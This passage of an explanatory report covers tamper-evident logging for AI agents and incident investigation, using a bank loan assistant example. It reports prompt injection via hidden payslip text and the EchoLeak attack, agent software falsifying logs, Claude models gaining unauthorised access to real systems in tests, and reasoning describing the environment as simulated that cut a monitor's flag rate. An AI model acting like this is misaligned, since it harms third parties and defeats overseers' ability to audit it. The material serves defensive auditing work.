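An outsider has to keep a copy of the latest hash to detect changes made by the bank itself. If the financial supervisor received f3d7 on Friday and the bank changes any of the four entries on Monday, the latest hash will no longer match the supervisor's copy. A real hash has 32 bytes and reveals almost nothing about the customers. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and logs agents' tool calls, provides its latest hash for outsiders to keep, because someone able to rewrite the whole log could otherwise do so undetected.

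| Protection | Can an intruder rewrite older entries unnoticed? | Can the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Yes | Yes |
| Chain with a fixed secret key | Yes, if he finds the key | Yes |
| Evolving keys | No | Yes, if it kept the old keys |
| Latest hash held by an outsider | No, up to the last copy | No, up to the last copy |

An intruder could still rewrite, undetected, any entries logged since the bank last sent out a hash. Suppose the assistant logs 200,000 actions a month, or one every 13 seconds on average. If the bank sends out a hash after every 100 actions, the intruder could rewrite up to about 22 minutes of entries. At night, when there are few applications, the gap between hashes would be much longer, so the bank should also send one at fixed times.

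The outsider could be a supervisor, a commercial timestamping service or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that logging 100,000 events, with one hash recorded per 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They see a blockchain as worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone they both trust. A bank and its supervisor can probably agree on a timestamping service, which may be simpler and cheaper.

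### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check one old entry in a hash chain, a supervisor has to process everything that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries, the root is

H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

where a, b, c and d are the hashes of the individual entries. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the bank provides that entry, a, and H(c ‖ d). The supervisor calculates b from the entry, combines it with a, and combines the result with H(c ‖ d). If this gives the root she already holds, the entry is authentic. She never sees the other three entries, which may concern other customers.

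This is an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries (2<sup>20</sup>) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. The loan assistant would take just over five months to write that many entries. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach found that their prototype needed a 3-kilobyte proof, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype could log 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine created the signatures.

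A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the supervisor holds the root of a four-entry log that has since grown to eight entries. The bank provides the hash that covers entries five to eight. She combines it with her old root, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes need more hashes, but the proof still grows slowly as the log grows.

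The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. If a certification authority wrongly issued a certificate for the bank's website, a criminal could impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a design that records certificates in public logs, so that anyone can look for suspicious ones and audit the logs. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, and applies the same method to the actions of AI agents. A bank could publish the roots of its loan log, although it can't publish the log itself.

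Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and that a log is not really tamper-evident if its keeper knows which entries no one will audit.

### False entries with valid hashes

A valid hash chain does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They made the software that runs the agent keep a hash chain over its own record while falsifying entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

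Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three at once, the software rejected the reply, prompted it for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls, though nothing in them looked wrong.

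Signatures and outside copies of the hash can't reveal an action that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails that a person approved. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so no check of the log alone can establish that a person approved every email. An auditor can disprove that claim by showing that the agent sent an email for which a complete record of approvals has no entry.

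A dishonest bank could also keep two logs and show one to its supervisor and the other to a court. Each would pass its own checks. When Bindschaedler and colleagues split a log this way at ten points, the hash chain and Merkle tree revealed none of the splits, but comparison with publicly recorded roots revealed all ten.

### Counters, witnesses and a second recorder

Each of these gaps has a partial remedy. Consecutive numbers reveal an entry missing from the middle of a log, and a closing entry with the total reveals a missing end. Neither method reveals an action that never received a number. The bank could have its mail server refuse any email without a valid log number, provided the assistant has no other way to send email.

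Crosby and Wallach suggest guarding against split logs by having auditors exchange the roots they have received, or by having the log's keeper publish the roots where everyone sees the same ones. Independent witnesses can also countersign each root, as in a 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Countersigning works as long as the witnesses compare roots and do not all collude with the bank.

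The most useful remedy for missing and false entries is a second recorder that the agent's software does not control. Dai and colleagues placed one such recorder where the software exchanges messages with the model, and another where it starts programs and changes files. They then compared this independent record with the agent's own. Anything found only in the independent record had been omitted from the agent's record, and anything found only in the agent's record had been invented or changed. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

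Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect alterations. In a separate set of records, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

A second recorder can miss an alteration if it receives the data after the change. In one experiment, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached the model or the agent's record. The record of messages to the model therefore contained the same false result. The recorder that monitored programs still caught all 11 cases because it had logged the failure code from the test itself. For the loan assistant, the equivalent would be logs from the mail server and the customer database, ideally run by a different team.

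Whoever runs the second recorder could alter its log too. Dai and colleagues found that the model supplier's stored copies of 708 requests and replies matched their own record exactly. A bank that rents its model could therefore check its log against the supplier's copies, if the contract requires the supplier to keep them.

Even with two records, it may be unclear what happened. In an example from Zhao, an agent's signed log contains three external emails, but the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account. Nobody can tell which unless the server also records which program sent each message.

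### Proposals for AI agents

Few agent developers have adopted these ideas. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that allows only new entries, but the framework itself wrote the log.

Several proposals from 2026 would change this, though none is binding. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists the integrity of evidence as one of five dimensions of auditability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to set up tamper-evident, protected logs. An IETF working group's draft on agent identity states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident", as Zhao reports. However, the draft's minimum fields do not include an action's details, so a log that met this minimum could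 show that the assistant asked to send an email without showing the intended recipient.

*Agent Audit Trail*, an individual draft that Sharif (2026) submitted to the IETF, links entries with hashes and makes signatures optional. Before a high-risk system changes anything outside itself, such as by sending a message, it must record the decision to allow this. A second entry then records the result. The decision is recorded first because an entry written afterwards cannot prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. For agents with verified identities, the draft recommends that a separate component write the log.

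The draft also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, which stores only their hashes, so the bank would have to keep the full text elsewhere for investigators.

An agent developer would struggle to choose among the many drafts that now overlap. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) describes at least seven others. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording an agent's conversations, and *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) focuses on tracing who authorised an agent that acts through other agents. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and many never become standards.

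Cost is not a good reason to wait. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their prototype on simulated agent activity.

| Version of the log | Typical time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 20 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Structured entries with a hash chain | 48 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| The same, with a Merkle tree and blockchain records | 48 microseconds | 512 bytes |

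About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to sign a batch. For the assistant's 200,000 actions a month, the full version would typically need about 10 seconds of computing time, plus about a minute for signing. It would take up roughly 100 megabytes, and the blockchain fees would be about $4.60, although they vary with the price of the cryptocurrency.

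### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

Data protection law may require the bank to erase an applicant's payslip, but removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to log only a hash of the payslip, as in the sample entry, and store the payslip itself encrypted. To erase it, the bank destroys the encryption key, which also makes backups unreadable, including those on write-once media.

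*aiAuthZ* uses a version of this method. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted content but keeps the entry, marks it as redacted, and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what the system decided.

Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only the event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can calculate it again. The bank would avoid this by using a separate random key for each application. For 10,000 applications a month, 32-byte keys would take up only 320 kilobytes.

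Someone could work out a short value, such as a monthly salary, from its leftover hash, just as they could with a hashed customer number. The bank should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and destroy the random value along with the key.

Sharif proposes replacing a deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original entry's hash. The next entry no longer matches the tombstone's content, so auditors following the draft would accept the stored hash instead. This keeps the log usable, but a dishonest insider could replace an incriminating entry and cite a privacy request. The bank should require a second person to approve each erasure and should record that approval in the chain.

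Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. Compliance depends partly on whether anyone can still link the remaining information, such as an application number, to a person.

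## How do logs help investigators after an incident?

Logs are usually good evidence of what an AI system did and in what order, but weaker evidence of why, partly because an agent's written reasons may not match the cause of its actions. Outsiders may also be unable to check an explanation if the company under investigation holds the only copy of the records. Both problems arose when Anthropic investigated tests in which its models had entered real companies' systems. The second also arose in a lawsuit against Tesla over a fatal crash.

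### From a complaint to an explanation

Suppose the bank's mail tool had failed to block the assistant's email on 14 March 2028, and the owner of file 90215 had complained on 20 April that a stranger knew her account details.

The bank should first preserve the evidence by suspending the automatic deletion of logs, copying them along with their hashes, and saving the versions of the model, prompts and tools that were in use. It should also ask its suppliers the same day to keep their records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. The complaint came 37 days after the email, so a supplier with a 30-day limit would already have deleted its copy.

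The next step is to align the clocks of the different machines. Suppose the assistant's machine sends a request at time t<sub>1</sub> and gets the reply at t<sub>4</sub>, by its own clock. The mail server receives the request at t<sub>2</sub> and replies at t<sub>3</sub>, by the server's clock. If messages take equally long in both directions, the server's clock is ahead by

((t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) + (t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>4</sub>)) / 2

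If the four times are 10:42:07.300, 10:41:52.340, 10:41:52.360 and 10:42:07.400, the result is −15 seconds, so the server's clock is slow. The two messages spent a total of 0.08 seconds in transit, so the estimate is wrong by at most 0.04 seconds.

The bank can then build a timeline.

| Log | Recorded time | Corrected time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | 10:41:55 | 10:41:55 | The assistant opens the payslip |
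| Customer database | 10:42:01 | 10:42:01 | The assistant opens file 90215 |
| Mail server | 10:41:52 | 10:42:07 | The file goes to an outside address |

According to the recorded times, the email went out before the assistant opened the payslip, which would seem to clear the applicant. The corrected times make the payslip a possible cause of the email again.

The bank finds the entry point by working backwards from the email to the text the model had just received, which contains the hidden line. It then must find out what else the attacker reached. It should list every file the assistant opened after reading the payslip, and search other applications for the same address or similar wording. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it covered all the relevant logs.

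Next, if the bank can recreate the original conditions, it tests the suspected cause by replaying the application with a dummy mail server. Suppose the assistant sends the file in 17 of 20 replays with the hidden line, but in none of 20 without it. This is strong evidence that the line caused the email. With only 20 replays, though, the true rate at which the assistant sends the file without the line could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

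Finally, the bank reports what it found. The report should separate events recorded in the logs from causes the bank inferred, because later evidence is more likely to change the inferences.

### What investigators need to know about an agent

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident analysis is still at an early stage in AI safety, and collecting reports does not reduce risk unless someone learns from them. Ezell and colleagues propose a method for analysing incidents involving AI agents, based on how investigators analyse human error in fields such as aviation. They treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into three kinds.

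| Kind of cause | Example at the bank | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, from training and design | The injection detector missed white text | The detector's log and a history of changes to it |
| Contextual factors, from the task and surroundings | The payslip contained an instruction, and the mail tool could send any file | The full input and the tool's permissions |
| Cognitive errors, in how the agent handled its task | The model treated the applicant's text as a command | The model's written reasoning and its actions |

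"Cognitive error" describes observable behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. The categories can overlap, but they are useful because each suggests a different remedy. The bank can restrict the mail tool itself, but only the developer can retrain the model.

Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, basic facts about the agent's tools, and logs with private details removed. Developers and deployers should keep more sensitive material, including complete logs from every component, for investigators who ask for it. They should also record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. The assistant's own log might not show, for example, that a clerk had added the fraudster's address to a list of approved recipients a week earlier.

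The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used a command hidden in an email. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the published advisories whether the model had failed to distinguish the command from a user's request, or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. They would also need documentation of Microsoft's patch to judge whether it was adequate.

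Even investigators with full access to a system may not be able to determine what caused an incident. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI itself was unsure of the cause. It suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

### How quickly must companies report?

Some reporting deadlines will pass long before an investigation is complete.

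| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
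| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |

Article 73's reporting deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The leaked file might count as such a breach. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, lists early warning for authorities and timely corrective measures among the purposes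 of the reporting duties.

Providers must investigate without delay, but until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the bank tried to fix the problem on the first afternoon by rewriting the assistant's instructions and kept no copy, nobody could test whether the old instructions had contributed to the incident. The bank could instead disconnect the assistant, preserve a copy and send a short initial report before repairing anything.

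According to Cuatrecasas, the Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include the rules that define a high-risk system. The bank therefore probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027, although Article 73 itself was not postponed and may have applied since August 2026.

The European Commission also does not appear to have issued its final guidance on Article 73. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, and still listed the guidance as under preparation when it proposed the Omnibus that November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

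Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a Commission template for these reports and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the law required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

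California's law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so it would not cover a leaked bank file.

### Four tests that reached real systems

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected.

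Anthropic identified the three incidents on the second day of its search and informed the organisations three days later. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before anyone found it.

The first search had missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million records. The first stage of the scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

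The records were detailed enough for investigators to follow each model step by step. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. It reached the internet at about action 30 and, at about action 1,400, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then installed. Even so, Anthropic had to correct its September assessment a day after publishing it. The correction changed the time the package had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems another model had entered from several to one.

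Causes were harder to establish. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it concluded that the models' behaviour was also a problem. They had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

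The new conclusion came partly from replays in which researchers edited the record and observed whether the model carried on.

| Model | Change to the record | Replays in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the systems were real | About 45%, much the same as without them |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A direct statement that a system was real | 0% by the original route |
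| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was a real business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | An explicit instruction not to access the target | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior evidently depended more on permission than on whether the target was real, so a prompt that clearly stated which systems were off limits might have prevented that incident.

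Replays can also show whether an outcome was typical. In one incident, an unreleased research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign in July. But when researchers later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. An experiment suggested that the model would have done better with more training on when to stop, some of which Anthropic had left out. The replays were limited because another model simulated the responses of outside systems, AI graders judged most of the results, and many replays began after the model had already started misbehaving. Anthropic has not yet examined the fourth incident in the same depth.

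### Can investigators trust a model's written reasoning?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Critics object that this text may not reflect what caused the action. Ezell and colleagues accept this but still recommend keeping the text. In one earlier test, an OpenAI model wrote out a plan to cheat before carrying it out. Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour.

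The Mythos 5 incident supports the objection. The model described 72% of the outputs it received as part of a simulation and clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. When researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

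Researchers could not settle the matter by asking the model afterwards. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they told it the question was private. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity showed weak signs of unstated doubt, which Anthropic considered inconclusive.

Misleading reasoning can also affect automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when its input included the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When researchers gave it the actions alone, it flagged about 50%. A bank that uses AI to search its logs should therefore run the search both with and without the assistant's explanations.

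Still, investigators can use a model's written reasoning to decide what to test. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was part of the exercise, and it mostly stopped when the researchers added evidence that it lacked permission, so its stated reason seems to have somewhat influenced its behaviour. If the loan assistant wrote that it had sent file 90215 because the customer had asked for it, the bank could look for that request in the log and, if it existed, replay the case without it.

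The rest of the record may also be unreliable. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A second recorder outside the agents' control would help expose such forgeries.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour, then hit a parked vehicle (Electrek, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

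The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* began in April 2021. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video recorded in the seconds before an Autopilot crash, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. A forensic expert they hired recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, which showed that the car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla then found its copy of the record.

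According to Fortune (2025), the data helped recreate what had gone wrong just before the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake in not providing the data earlier and had not withheld it deliberately. It also argued that the evidence about missing data was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026), the award against the company was $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The $43 million was Tesla's share of a total of about $129 million. It is unclear how much the recovered data influenced the jury, which also heard about other crashes.

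Tesla asked the court to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

### Who could check the records?

In both cases, the company whose product was under investigation held the most important records.

| Question | Anthropic's tests | *Benavides v. Tesla* |
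|---|---|---|
| Who held the records? | Anthropic | Tesla, though some data survived in the car |
| Could outsiders check them? | METR could, under an agreement with Anthropic, and anyone could read one published transcript | The plaintiffs could, after hiring an expert and going to court |
| What was missing? | Some runs in the first search, and a root cause in training | Data and video from just before the crash, until the plaintiffs recovered them |

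Anthropic disclosed incidents that the victims had not noticed, then published evidence against its own first explanation. But both disclosures depended on Anthropic's willingness to search and publish. METR's agreement gives it broad access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

Investigators may have access to evidence that the public cannot see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so readers at least know that they cannot fully check the conclusions.

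A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but the plaintiffs may have to know that the evidence exists. The Benavides plaintiffs had the car's computer to examine, but the owner of file 90215 would have no such device and might have to rely on the bank's assurance that it had searched every log. If the bank had to give her or its supervisor a list of the relevant logs and their holders, they would at least know what to request.
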